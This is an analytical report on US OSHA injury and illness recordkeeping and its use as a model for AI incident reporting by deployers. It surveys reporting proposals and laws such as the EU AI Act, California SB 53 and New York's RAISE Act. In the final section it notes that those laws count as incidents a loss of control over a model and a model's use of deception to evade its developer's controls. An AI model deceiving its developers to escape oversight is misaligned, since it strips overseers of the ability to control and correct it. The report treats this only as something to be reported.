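# OSHA injury and illness recordkeeping as a model for AI harm reporting

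## How a workplace injury becomes an official record

Employers in many US industries must record their workers' serious work-related injuries and illnesses on Form 300, usually called the 300 log. The form comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets and enforces workplace safety rules. Part 1904 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the recordkeeping requirements. Sawmills, bakeries, hospitals and grocery stores all use the same test to decide what to record, and they fill in the same columns.

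The OSHA log is relevant to AI policy because ordinary employers have to keep it. Proposals for reporting AI incidents (events in which an AI system contributed to harm) mostly borrow from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where specialist regulators oversee specialist operators. A rule for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work or services, would also cover warehouses, shops and landlords, which have no tradition of reporting to such regulators. OSHA has required organisations like these to record work-related injuries and illnesses in a single format since 1971.

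Recording a case means writing it in one's own log, while reporting it means sending it to an authority. Employers send many of the cases they record only as part of a yearly total, or not at all.

### Who keeps a log

A company that had ten or fewer employees at all times during the previous calendar year does not have to keep OSHA injury and illness records. The limit applies to peak headcount across the whole company, so a firm of eight that hired four people for December would lose the exemption the following year. Some industries are also exempt. The list in eCFR's *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the government's online text of Part 1904, includes software publishers, data processing and hosting, and computer systems design. It also includes web search portals, scientific research services, banks, insurers, law firms, doctors' offices, schools and universities.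 Most businesses that build AI systems would fall under those headings, as would many that deploy them.

The industry exemption applies to each establishment separately, so a company with a software office and a warehouse keeps a log only for the warehouse. OSHA or the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the national injury figures, can still require an employer under either exemption to keep records by notifying it in writing. Every employer covered by the Occupational Safety and Health Act, however small, must also report deaths and a few kinds of severe injury directly to OSHA.

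An employer that keeps a log must record the cases of everyone on its payroll, including part-time and seasonal workers, and of workers on another company's payroll whom it supervises day to day. If a temp agency sends a packer to a warehouse and the warehouse's foreman directs the work, the warehouse records the packer's injury. OSHA tells the two companies to coordinate so that the case appears on only one log. Employers do not log cases involving self-employed people, customers or passers-by.

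### Work-related, new and serious

An employer must record an injury or illness if it is work-related, is a new case, and meets a severity criterion. OSHA calls such a case recordable.

OSHA defines work-relatedness broadly. An injury or illness qualifies if an event or exposure in the work environment caused it, contributed to it, or significantly aggravated a condition the worker already had, even if work was not the main cause. OSHA presumes that a case is work-related if the event or exposure happened in the work environment, unless one of nine listed exceptions applies. The work environment includes the premises, any other place where employees are working, and the equipment and materials they use.

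Most of the exceptions are narrow. Choking on a sandwich at work is not work-related, but food poisoning from food the employer supplied is. Other exceptions cover symptoms that surface at work but come solely from something outside it, voluntary exercise classes and flu shots, personal grooming, self-inflicted injuries, commuters' car accidents in the company car park, and the common cold and flu. Five of the nine exceptions apply only when the excluded cause is the sole cause, so a case with mixed causes still counts as work-related. For people who work at home, an injury counts only if it relates directly to the work and not to the house. Dropping a box of work documents on a foot therefore counts, but tripping over the family dog while rushing to answer a work call does not.

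OSHA reverses the presumption of work-relatedness for mental illness. The employer treats the illness as unrelated to work unless the employee volunteers an opinion from a physician or other licensed professional with appropriate training, such as a psychologist or psychiatric nurse practitioner, that the employee has a mental illness and that it is work-related. Psychological harm that nobody comes forward about is therefore not recorded. A warehouse worker with a broken wrist doesn't have to prove anything to get onto the log, while a colleague with depression caused by the same job has to get a professional opinion and give it to the employer.

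This broad presumption is easier on employers because an entry is not an admission of fault. Under a note at the start of Part 1904, recording or reporting a case "does not mean that the employer or employee was at fault". It also does not mean that anyone broke an OSHA rule or that the worker qualifies for compensation. The employer has to decide whether work contributed to the harm, but can leave the question of blame to other proceedings.

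The new-case test stops employers from counting one injury twice. A case is new if the employee has never had a recorded injury or illness of the same type in the same part of the body, or had one but recovered completely before something at work brought the symptoms back. Employers record silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaled dust, on the log only once because its symptoms can return without new exposure, but they record occupational asthma each time an exposure at work triggers an episode. Employers don't have to ask a doctor whether a case is new, but if they do, they must follow the doctor's answer.

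That leaves severity. A work-related new case is recordable if any of the following comes of it:

- the worker dies
- the worker misses at least one day after the day of the injury
- the worker goes onto restricted work or moves to a different job
- the worker needs medical treatment that goes further than first aid
- the worker passes out, however briefly
- a doctor or other licensed health professional diagnoses a significant condition, which always includes cancer, chronic irreversible disease, a fractured or cracked bone and a punctured eardrum

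Work counts as restricted when the employer or a health professional keeps the worker from working a full day or from doing a routine function of the job, meaning one the worker does at least once a week. If a doctor writes only "light duty", the employer may ask the doctor whether the worker can do all the usual tasks for the usual hours. If the doctor doesn't answer, the employer must record the case as restricted work.

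A few kinds of cases have their own recording criteria, including hearing loss, tuberculosis, and removal from a job under the medical surveillance rules for substances such as lead. Employers must also record every work-related needlestick or cut from a sharp object contaminated with another person's blood, even if the wound is trivial and no infection follows. This is the closest the log comes to including near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A pallet that falls from a rack and lands beside a worker, for example, is not recordable under any criterion.

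### A cut hand

Suppose a packer cuts her palm on a clean box knife. The injury is presumed to be work-related because it happened in the work environment. No exception applies, and she has never had such an injury before. Whether the cut goes in the log now depends on what happens to her next.

| What follows the cut | Recordable? | Entry on the 300 log |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly bandage, normal work | No | None |
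| Sutures, normal work | Yes | Column J, "other recordable cases" |
| Sutures, then four days without the lifting she does every week | Yes | Column I, job transfer or restriction, with 4 days in column L |
| Sutures, then three days off work because of the cut | Yes | Column H, days away from work, with 3 days in column K |
| Butterfly bandage, then three days off work because of the cut | Yes | Column H, with 3 days in column K |

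The first two rows depend on OSHA's definition of first aid, which covers only the fourteen treatments listed in Part 1904. The list includes butterfly bandages but not sutures or staples. Whoever fills in the log checks the clinic's treatment against the list rather than judging how bad the wound was, so a supervisor with no medical training can get the right answer.

The list classifies some similar kinds of care differently. Massage and tetanus shots are first aid, but physical therapy and rabies vaccines are medical treatment. Ibuprofen is first aid at over-the-counter strength, but the case becomes recordable if a doctor recommends it at prescription strength. X-rays, blood tests and visits to a doctor solely for observation or counselling do not count as treatment. The classification does not depend on who gives the care, so a butterfly bandage is first aid even when a surgeon applies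 it.

Other rules keep the worker's choices from changing the entry. If the doctor recommends sutures and the packer refuses them, the employer still records the case. If the doctor tells her to stay home for three days and she returns early, on Wednesday, the employer still enters three days away. If the doctor clears her to return on Thursday and she stays home until Monday, the count stops at Thursday. The employer counts calendar days, including weekends, starting the day after the injury and stopping at 180.

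The lookup classifies an injury by its treatment, so it does not directly measure the wound. One of two identical cuts can be recorded and the other left out because two clinicians prefer different ways of closing the wound, and an employer who wants a short log has a reason to care which one the clinic picks. But an inspector who later checks the log against the clinic's notes has something definite to compare.

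### The forms

Employers enter a recordable case on two forms. On the 300 log, they fill in a row with the case number, the worker's name and job title, the date, the place, and a line or two on the injury and its cause, such as "second degree burns on right forearm from acetylene torch". They then tick one of four outcome columns, which run from G (death) to J (the least serious). OSHA instructs them to choose the most serious outcome that applies. In the last columns, they classify the case as an injury or as one of five groups of illness: skin disorders, respiratory conditions, poisoning, hearing loss and all others.

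Form 301 describes a single case. Its eighteen fields include what the employee was doing just before the incident, what happened, what the injury was, and which object or substance harmed the employee. One of the sample answers printed on the form is "When ladder slipped on wet floor, worker fell 20 feet". Employers may instead use an insurance or workers' compensation form that contains the same information, and many do, so they don't have to write the same account twice.

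Form 300A, the annual summary, lists the column totals from the log, the average number of employees and the total hours they worked. An establishment with no cases must still fill it in, entering zeros for the case totals. The hours are used to calculate the incident rate, which makes it possible to compare workplaces of different sizes. The rate is the number of recordable cases multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. This gives the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year, since 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours. A plant with six cases and 400,000 hours has a rate of 3.

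OSHA estimates that the log takes 14 minutes on average to complete, a Form 301 takes 22 and a Form 300A takes 58. OSHA (2024) put the total paperwork burden of Part 1904 at about 2.16 million hours across all employers.

The employer has seven calendar days from learning of a recordable case to enter it on the log and complete the Form 301. eCFR's *Other OSHA Injury and Illness Recordkeeping Requirements*, the August 2026 text of the rules on keeping and sharing the records, requires employers to keep the forms for five years after the year they cover. During that time, they must add newly discovered cases to the log and correct entries whose outcome has changed. If the packer's cut becomes infected in the second week and she misses a month, the employer crosses out the tick in column J and adds one in column H. Updating the other two forms is optional.

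At the end of each year, the employer reviews the log, and a company executive signs the summary, Form 300A. The signatory must be an owner (in a sole proprietorship or partnership), a corporate officer, the most senior official at the site, or that official's immediate supervisor. The executive certifies a reasonable belief that the summary is correct and complete, based on knowledge of how the company records its cases. The employer then posts only Form 300A where staff notices usually hang, from 1 February to 30 April.

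Employers do not post the log itself, but current and former employees can ask for the log of any site where they have worked. The employer must provide a copy by the end of the next business day, with the names left in. A union that represents workers at the site has the same right. Employers must give government inspectors the records within four business hours of a request.

Because co-workers can read the names in the record, OSHA requires employers to write "privacy case" instead of the name for injuries to intimate body parts or the reproductive system, injuries from sexual assault, mental illnesses, HIV, hepatitis, tuberculosis, contaminated needlesticks, and any other illness if the worker asks to stay anonymous. The employer keeps a separate confidential list that matches names to case numbers. If the description might identify the person, the employer may make it less specific,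 for example by recording a sexual assault as "injury from assault", but the cause and general severity must remain clear.

This process depends on the employer hearing about the injury. Employers must therefore set up a reasonable procedure for workers to report injuries. A procedure is not reasonable if it would deter a reasonable employee from reporting. Employers may not fire or otherwise punish anyone for using the procedure.

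### What goes to the government, and when

An employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an in-patient hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye within twenty-four hours. Both periods begin when the employer or its agent learns of the event and its link to work. The report must include where and when the incident happened, who was hurt, a brief description and a contact. Employers can report by telephone, in person or online, but a message on a closed office's answering machine does not count.

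Employers must report deaths and certain severe injuries to OSHA even if they keep no injury log, so a six-person software firm must report a death at work. But they need to report a death only if it occurs within thirty days of the incident, and a hospitalisation, amputation or eye loss only if it occurs within twenty-four hours. They do not have to report a hospital admission solely for observation or tests, or injuries and deaths from a crash on a public road outside a construction zone. Employers who keep a log must still record in it a death from such a crash, or a work-related death that occurs after the thirty-day limit.

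Annual electronic submission is a separate routine, and it covers three groups of establishments:

- Those with 250 or more employees that must keep records send the data from Form 300A.
- Those with 20 to 249 employees in designated industries, such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing, send the same data.
- Those with 100 or more employees in a second, narrower set of industries also send the case-by-case data from Forms 300 and 301, without the names of employees or the doctors who treated them.

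Establishments in exempt industries, whatever their size, do not have to send OSHA injury and illness records unless it asks for them. For example, a software publisher's office with 5,000 staff does not have to file each year.

The deadline for filing 2026 data online is 2 March 2027, a month after the summary is posted in the workplace. Posting the summary does not replace filing online, or vice versa. Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online* (2026) describes the case of Triangle Associates, a Michigan company that had its 2021 summary on paper but had not filed it online. The state's safety agency cited the company, and in May 2025 a circuit court judge upheld the citation and a $600 penalty.

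### How the rule has changed

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is the legal basis for the log. OSHA issued the first recordkeeping regulations in July 1971 and rewrote them, together with the forms, in January 2001. Electronic submission has been the contested part. According to National Law Review's *OSHA Proposes Expanding Electronic Recordkeeping Rule to Add Smaller Employers*, employers objected to a 2016 rule because they feared that OSHA would publish individual cases, and the first Trump administration then cut the requirement back to the summary form. OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023) restored case-level submission for establishments with 100 or more employees in designated industries. Changes since then have been small. In July 2025 OSHA dropped a 2010 proposal to give musculoskeletal disorders, such as back strain and carpal tunnel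 syndrome, their own column. OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements* (2025) argued that a bare total of such varied conditions would not show what had caused them or how to prevent them. The same day, OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to COVID-19 in Healthcare Settings* (2025) proposed deleting the separate COVID-19 recording and reporting rules for health care. Gilmore and Jillings (2026), in *Updated Enforcement Policy for Recording and Reporting of COVID-19 cases*, told OSHA's regional offices to stop citing any employer for failing to record or report COVID-19 under Part 1904. The memo brings enforcement into line with the exception for colds and flu but does not change the regulation's wording. According to a summary by the law firm Orr & Reno (2026), the federal regulatory agenda of July 2026 has 30 OSHA items, which include the removal of the health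 care COVID-19 rules but no amendment to Part 1904.

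## How accurate the injury records are and what they are used for

Outsiders usually judge a workplace's safety by its incident rate. The plant with six cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3.0. If the manager leaves two of those cases off the log, the rate drops to 2.0, which is below the US private-sector average (2.3 in 2025).

### The national survey

That average comes from the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates national figures from the log totals and hours worked that it collects from roughly 200,000 employers each year. The bureau's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) estimates that private industry had 2.4 million cases in 2025, the fewest in a series that goes back to 2003. About 842,500 of them involved days away from work, and another 558,300 involved a job transfer or restricted duties. Rates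 ranged from 0.3 in finance and insurance to 4.4 in transportation and warehousing. With government workers included, the total was 3.1 million cases and the rate was 2.5, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Minnesota Reports Record-Low Estimated Workplace Injury and Illness Rate for 2025* (2026).

Recorded illnesses fell by 38,600 between 2024 and 2025. Respiratory cases, which had jumped from 10,800 in 2019 to 428,700 in the first year of COVID-19, accounted for 36,500 of that drop. Recorded injuries have declined more steadily, by about 15% since 2016. Workplaces may have become safer, or employers may be recording fewer injuries, but the survey can't distinguish between the two because the Bureau doesn't verify what employers send. Reliable Plant, a trade publication, reported this lack of verification in its account of a 2009 federal audit.

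The Bureau also has fewer people to look into such questions. *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* (Gelman, 2026), a commentary by a workers' compensation lawyer, cites an analysis of personnel data that found the Bureau lost 364 full-time staff, about 19%, between January 2025 and August 2026. Gelman found no evidence that anyone had altered the Bureau's figures.

### How many cases are missing

Researchers test the survey by matching it against a second list of injured workers, usually workers' compensation claims. Suppose a state's insurers list 800 injuries, the survey lists 600, and 480 appear on both lists. The survey then includes 60% of the insurers' injuries. If it includes the same share of all injuries, the true total is 600 ÷ 0.6, or 1,000, including some that appear on neither list. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture.

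The estimated total depends on the assumptions that injuries are logged and claimed independently and that records of the same injury are matched correctly. An employer that logs an injury may also be more likely to help the worker file a claim, which increases the overlap between logs and claims and makes the estimate too low. Misspelled names and wrong dates hide real matches and make the estimate too high.

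*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) compared Michigan's survey records for 1999 to 2001 with compensation claims and other state records, including reports of occupational disease. The national system missed 61% of the cases found, and up to 68% when capture-recapture was used to estimate cases missing from every source. These figures are near the top of the range of outside estimates, which was 20% to 70% in a 2008 review by the Bureau's John Ruser, according to Gelman.

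Criticism of this kind led the Bureau of Labor Statistics to begin its own research in 2009. Its *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research* accepts that the survey misses cases, but describes the size of the gap as varying "dramatically" with factors such as the matching method. In Washington State, researchers found about 70% of eligible compensation claims in the survey. That looks much better than Michigan's result, but it covers only injuries for which somebody filed a claim, so it leaves out any that workers told nobody about. The two results also come from different states and years, so neither makes a good national correction factor.

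Some kinds of cases are more likely to be missing than others. A Bureau-sponsored study by Pierce, Nestoriak and Boden, summarised by Gelman, found that the survey was worst at capturing conditions with a less obvious link to work, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, and claims that workers filed long after the injury. Diseases that take years to appear are also hard to capture in an annual survey. An employer's duty to add newly discovered cases to an old log ends after five years, and some dust diseases take longer than that to appear, so the log is less reliable for lung damage than for injuries such as broken arms.

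The Bureau of Labor Statistics tried asking workers directly about their injuries in a household survey in 2017 and 2018. Workers could supply injury data, but with less detail and accuracy than employers could.

### Summaries that never reach OSHA

An employer can also keep a complete and accurate log but never send OSHA the annual summary. This doesn't affect the national survey, which collects its data separately, but it means OSHA has no figures for that workplace. The Bureau can't supply them because it promises employers confidentiality and doesn't give OSHA their names.

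In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated how often establishments fail to file required injury records. It used Census data on industry and size to estimate how many establishments had to file, then counted the filings it could match to that group.

| Establishments | 2016 data | 2017 data | 2018 data |
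|---|---|---|---|
| Had to file (estimate) | 451,000 | 454,000 | 459,000 |
| Had a summary on file | 159,000 | 189,000 | 212,000 |
| Share that filed | 35% | 42% | 46% |

These shares are probably a little low because the auditors excluded about 27% of the records they received. Of the excluded records, 44% were left out for technical reasons such as a missing industry code. Even if all of those came from establishments that had to file, the three-year share would rise only from 41% to about 48%. GAO also cautioned that its estimates alone can't establish who broke the law.

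The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), an audit of warehouse safety, extended the period to 2020 and found that an average of 59% of establishments had failed to file. The inspector general cited this figure again in November 2026, but Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) makes clear that it is the old measurement, so the rate today could be higher or lower. The 2023 audit attributed part of the problem to OSHA's inability to tell which establishments had to file. OSHA had stopped checking its list of suspected non-filers by hand in 2014 because it took too long, and without that check it believed it could not cite anyone remotely.

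Some of the summaries that OSHA did receive look doubtful. For fiscal year 2020, the inspector general's auditors found 195 warehousing and online retail sites that reported a year with no injuries or illnesses, although each had at least 100 employees and the largest had 1,935. At the 2021 national rate of 2.7 cases per 100 full-time workers, a site with 100 full-time workers has roughly a 7% chance of a year with no cases if injuries happen at random, so a single zero from a site that size is weak evidence of underreporting. A site with 1,000 would expect 27 cases, and a true zero there is almost impossible. OSHA could have found these sites by sorting a spreadsheet, but it had not audited the accuracy of injury data on its own initiative since 2009.

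Urgent reports of severe injuries are also incomplete. OSHA's 2016 review of the first year of its expanded reporting rule estimated that employers were failing to report perhaps half or more of severe injuries. A 2018 audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, summarized in the office's warehouse report, found that OSHA had no controls to ensure that it knew of all deaths and serious injuries, gave its staff too little guidance on detecting unreported ones, and did not consistently cite employers that reported late.

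### Why employers and workers leave cases out

Employers decide whether their own cases are recordable, and some make honest mistakes. Researchers who interviewed employers for the Bureau between 2012 and 2014 found that confusion about the recording rules led some to leave cases out and others to put them in the wrong category. The Bureau could not determine the leading cause of the undercount. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions would reduce honest mistakes but not deliberate underreporting by managers who want a low count.

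Employers and workers both have reasons to keep injuries off the log. GAO's 2009 report, *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury and Illness Data*, listed higher compensation costs and the risk of losing contract bids among employers' motives. Customers who hire contractors often ask for the incident rate, so one more recorded injury can lose a small firm a contract. Some managers' bonuses also depend on the rate. Workers wouldn't report injuries because they feared dismissal or discipline. If a crew earns a prize for an injury-free month, a packer with a cut hand also has to consider that reporting it could lose her colleagues the prize.

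GAO surveyed occupational health practitioners for the 2009 report, and more than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to give too little treatment so that an injury would stay off the log. Claims Journal (2009) reported the same finding and added that OSHA's inspectors often did not interview workers when they audited an employer's records. The first-aid list makes this kind of pressure possible because a supervisor who persuades a doctor to use a butterfly bandage instead of sutures can keep an injury off the log without falsifying anything. An inspector who compares the log with the medical file will then find that they agree.

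Employers also have an incentive not to file. OSHA uses the summaries to choose sites for inspection, and according to the 2023 audit, an employer that files nothing is less likely to be chosen.

### Checks on the employer

Part 1904 gives workers ways to catch omissions. Besides the log, an injured worker can get the Form 301 for their case by the end of the next business day, and the first copy is free. A union can get these forms for the workers it represents within seven calendar days, but only the part that describes the event. The eCFR text also cites section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects people who report an injury, ask for the records or file a safety complaint. But a worker has only thirty days to bring a retaliation complaint under that section, and only the Labor Department can take the case to court. A warehouse packer on a temporary contract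 may reasonably decide not to ask for the log.

Fines are small and uncommon. The federal maximum for an ordinary recordkeeping violation was $16,550 in 2025, and actual penalties can be far lower, such as the $600 Triangle Associates had to pay in Michigan. According to GAO, OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers in 2019 that might not have filed, and mailed reminders to about 27,000 of them. Between mid-December 2017 and September 2019, it cited 255 employers for not filing, each after an on-site inspection. *Watchdog Finds OSHA Injury Reporting Woes, Limited Enforcement*, from House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, reports that OSHA told GAO it had no budget to contact the other 193,000.

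OSHA also has little time to act, because the Act bars citations more than six months after a violation occurs. In 2006 OSHA cited AKM, a construction firm that traded as Volks Constructors, for leaving injuries off its logs as far back as 2002. OSHA argued that the violation continued for the five years the firm had to keep each log. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, disagreed. It ruled that the violation occurred when the seven days for making the entry ran out, so the six months started then. If an employer learns of a recordable injury on 1 March and never records it, OSHA has until about 8 September to find out and issue a citation.

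OSHA responded in December 2016 with a rule that the duty to record an injury continues throughout the five years employers must keep their records. Congress repealed the rule in 2017 under the Congressional Review Act, which also stops an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form. Representative Bobby Scott backed a bill in 2021 to reverse the repeal, but it did not pass. Employers must still correct old logs, but OSHA has little power to punish those that don't. The court's ruling also limits citations for missing summaries. OSHA sent its reminder postcards in June or July, three to four months after the filing deadline, when much of the six-month window for citations had passed.

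Officials at OSHA's area offices told GAO that the 2012 decision helped explain later swings in the number of recordkeeping citations. They also pointed to the 2015 rule that expanded severe-injury reporting, which created new violations to cite, so the citation totals alone don't show how much effect the decision had.

### Choosing where to inspect

OSHA uses the summaries mainly for Site-Specific Targeting, a programme of full inspections at workplaces chosen using their own injury data. The programme uses a narrower incident rate that counts only cases with days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer. The pool includes sites with high rates, sites with rising rates, some with suspiciously low rates, and some that failed to file. Including non-filers gives employers only a very small reason to file, because on average OSHA inspected 379 of 239,886 suspected non-filers, according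 to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General.

The software draws sites at random from the whole pool, so the most dangerous workplaces are not necessarily selected first. Area offices then decide how many of the selected sites to visit, if any. OSHA inspected 23 warehouses in one round of the programme and 6 in the next. The industry has nearly 20,000 establishments and twice the national injury rate. Complaints, referrals and accidents, rather than the log, prompted most warehouse inspections during the audit period.

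The inspections do reduce injuries. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an earlier version of the programme, in which OSHA had more high-rate workplaces on its list than it could inspect and chose among them at random. By comparing the workplaces OSHA inspected with those it did not, they found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting those workplaces instead.

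This is good evidence for inspecting workplaces and for having records that help an agency choose which ones to inspect. It doesn't show that keeping a log makes a workplace safer, because the workplaces in both groups kept one. The 9% figure also relies on employers' own injury counts, so it understates the benefit if an OSHA visit leads managers to record more carefully and overstates it if the visit leads them to hide cases.

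*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examined the effect of OSHA's press releases about employers whose fines passed a set threshold. After a press release, inspections of similar workplaces within five kilometres found 73% fewer violations, an effect that would otherwise have taken about 210 inspections. But the press releases named companies that inspectors had caught breaking safety rules. A table of incident rates on a government website is much less newsworthy, so the study provides little evidence about whether publishing one would have a similar effect.

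### Warehouse quotas

Injury rates have also become evidence in the dispute over software that sets and monitors the pace of warehouse work. Warehouses recorded 5.5 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2021, compared with 2.7 across all industries. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General linked the danger to delivery quotas. It also noted that overexertion and similar bodily strain caused 47% of the warehouse injuries in the Bureau's detailed data for 2016 to 2020. Parker, a former head of OSHA, made the causal claim more directly in *Testimony of the Hon. Douglas L. Parker* (2026). He told a House subcommittee that algorithmic management can lead workers to skip water and bathroom breaks or speed up to an unsafe pace, but he offered no injury rates to measure the effect.

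The injury logs could not easily show whether quotas caused injuries. A high injury rate in a warehouse with quotas could also come from heavy loads, bad shelving or inexperienced staff, and Form 301 has no field for the pace of work or the software that set it. Industry codes make comparison harder still because companies choose their own. Some companies with large warehouses register as online retailers, a group in which 46% of the establishments that had to file injury data did not. OSHA inspected 67 Amazon sites in that category during the audit period, each with between 250 and 5,800 employees, and none had submitted its data.

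California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, uses a high injury rate only as a reason to consider an investigation. The law requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and bars them from enforcing quotas that keep people from taking meal, rest or bathroom breaks or from following safety law. If a site's or employer's annual injury rate is at least 1.5 times the warehousing average, the state Labor Commissioner must decide whether to investigate for violations of the quota rules. The rate does not have to prove that a quota caused any injuries, because the investigator can request the quota and the work-speed data.

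A fixed threshold makes each entry matter more to the employer. With the 2025 national average of 4.4 injuries per 100 warehouse workers, the threshold would be 6.6, or 33 injuries a year at a site with 500 full-time workers. A site that had 34 injuries but recorded 32 would fall below the threshold. If every warehouse left out the same share of its injuries, the comparison would still work, because the average would fall along with each site's rate. But if some employers record faithfully and others don't, the faithful ones are more likely to draw the Commissioner's attention.

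## Using the injury log as a template for reporting by AI deployers

A log for AI deployers would begin with a field for the software involved, which OSHA's forms lack. The deployer would make an entry whenever one of its AI systems contributed to harm, whether to a worker, a customer or a benefits claimant. Several authors have proposed reporting schemes for AI incidents, and some mention workplace safety, but none of the proposals described below is based on OSHA's 300 log.

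### What others have proposed

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, look for lessons in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven features: its goal, who sends and receives the reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. They leave workplace safety and healthcare out of their table classifying individual systems because reporting there is "highly decentralized and sometimes irregular", with individual employers and hospitals doing much of it.

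That fairly describes how injury records reach OSHA, since many establishments never file, but not the rules themselves, which are uniform across industries. Wei and Heim also define reporting as passing information to an institution with an oversight role, whereas Part 1904 mostly requires recording. The log could still have had a row in their table as a system that is compulsory, limited to safety, almost entirely about actual harm, open to co-workers with names included, and sometimes followed by an inspection.

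The log is worth studying partly because it is decentralised, and AI deployers are just as scattered as employers. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If people harmed by AI do the same, deployers will usually be the first to hear about the harm. Deployers also have better evidence than outsiders. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public incident databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, while developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems.

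Many AI proposals skip the practical questions that Part 1904 settles. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles against their seven features and found that only three covered them all. Eighteen did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory, and 13 did not fully specify who would send and receive the reports.

Dixon and Frase (2024) set out a more developed plan in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The first reporting route would require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. A second would let individuals and groups report others voluntarily, and a third would be for the public, journalists and watchdogs. A single authority would set minimum requirements for agencies to adapt, and an independent board would investigate significant incidents. Dixon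 and Frase wanted a compulsory route partly because voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

Dixon and Frase's 2025 follow-up lists what a standard report should contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) summarises the components as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Form 301 already covers most of this for an injury, apart from the technical data. But the 2024 paper considers only reports to an outside body and explicitly excludes records that companies keep for themselves, so the CSET plan has no counterpart to the 300 log. Dixon and Frase mention occupational safety once, in a list of fields that use incident reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*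 (2025) also mentions it only in passing.

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes compulsory reporting of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and voluntary reporting of near misses and operational failures. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports this proposal along with an objection from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer warned that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and collect information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents.

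The closest thing to a recording proposal comes from McGregor (2026), founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. The log would be voluntary and private, and the people harmed would have no right to read it.

### What the law requires now

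Legal reporting duties depend on how a law defines an incident. The most widely used general definition, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition sets no minimum severity. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, proposes using it for a federal incident hub that would cover cases such as discriminatory tenant screening.

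Legislators have chosen narrower triggers, and most of their rules apply to developers.

| Measure | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | Immediately |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
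| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours |
| H.R. 9333 (federal bill) | Nobody | Voluntary reports of flaws | None |

The European definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's but requires most harms to be more severe. Damage to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The clause on breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights sets no severity requirement, so a relatively modest harm could count if it involved a breach of one of those laws.

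Article 26 is the only measure in the table that binds deployers. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must first inform the provider (the company that put the system on the market), then the importer or distributor and the national authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these are technical records of how the system operated, not a list of people harmed. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions, so deployers may not have to comply yet.

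The California and New York laws are aimed at the companies that train the most capable models. Their shared definition of a reportable incident covers the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over the model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that materially raises that risk. A hospital or landlord that merely uses a chatbot has nothing to report under this definition. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

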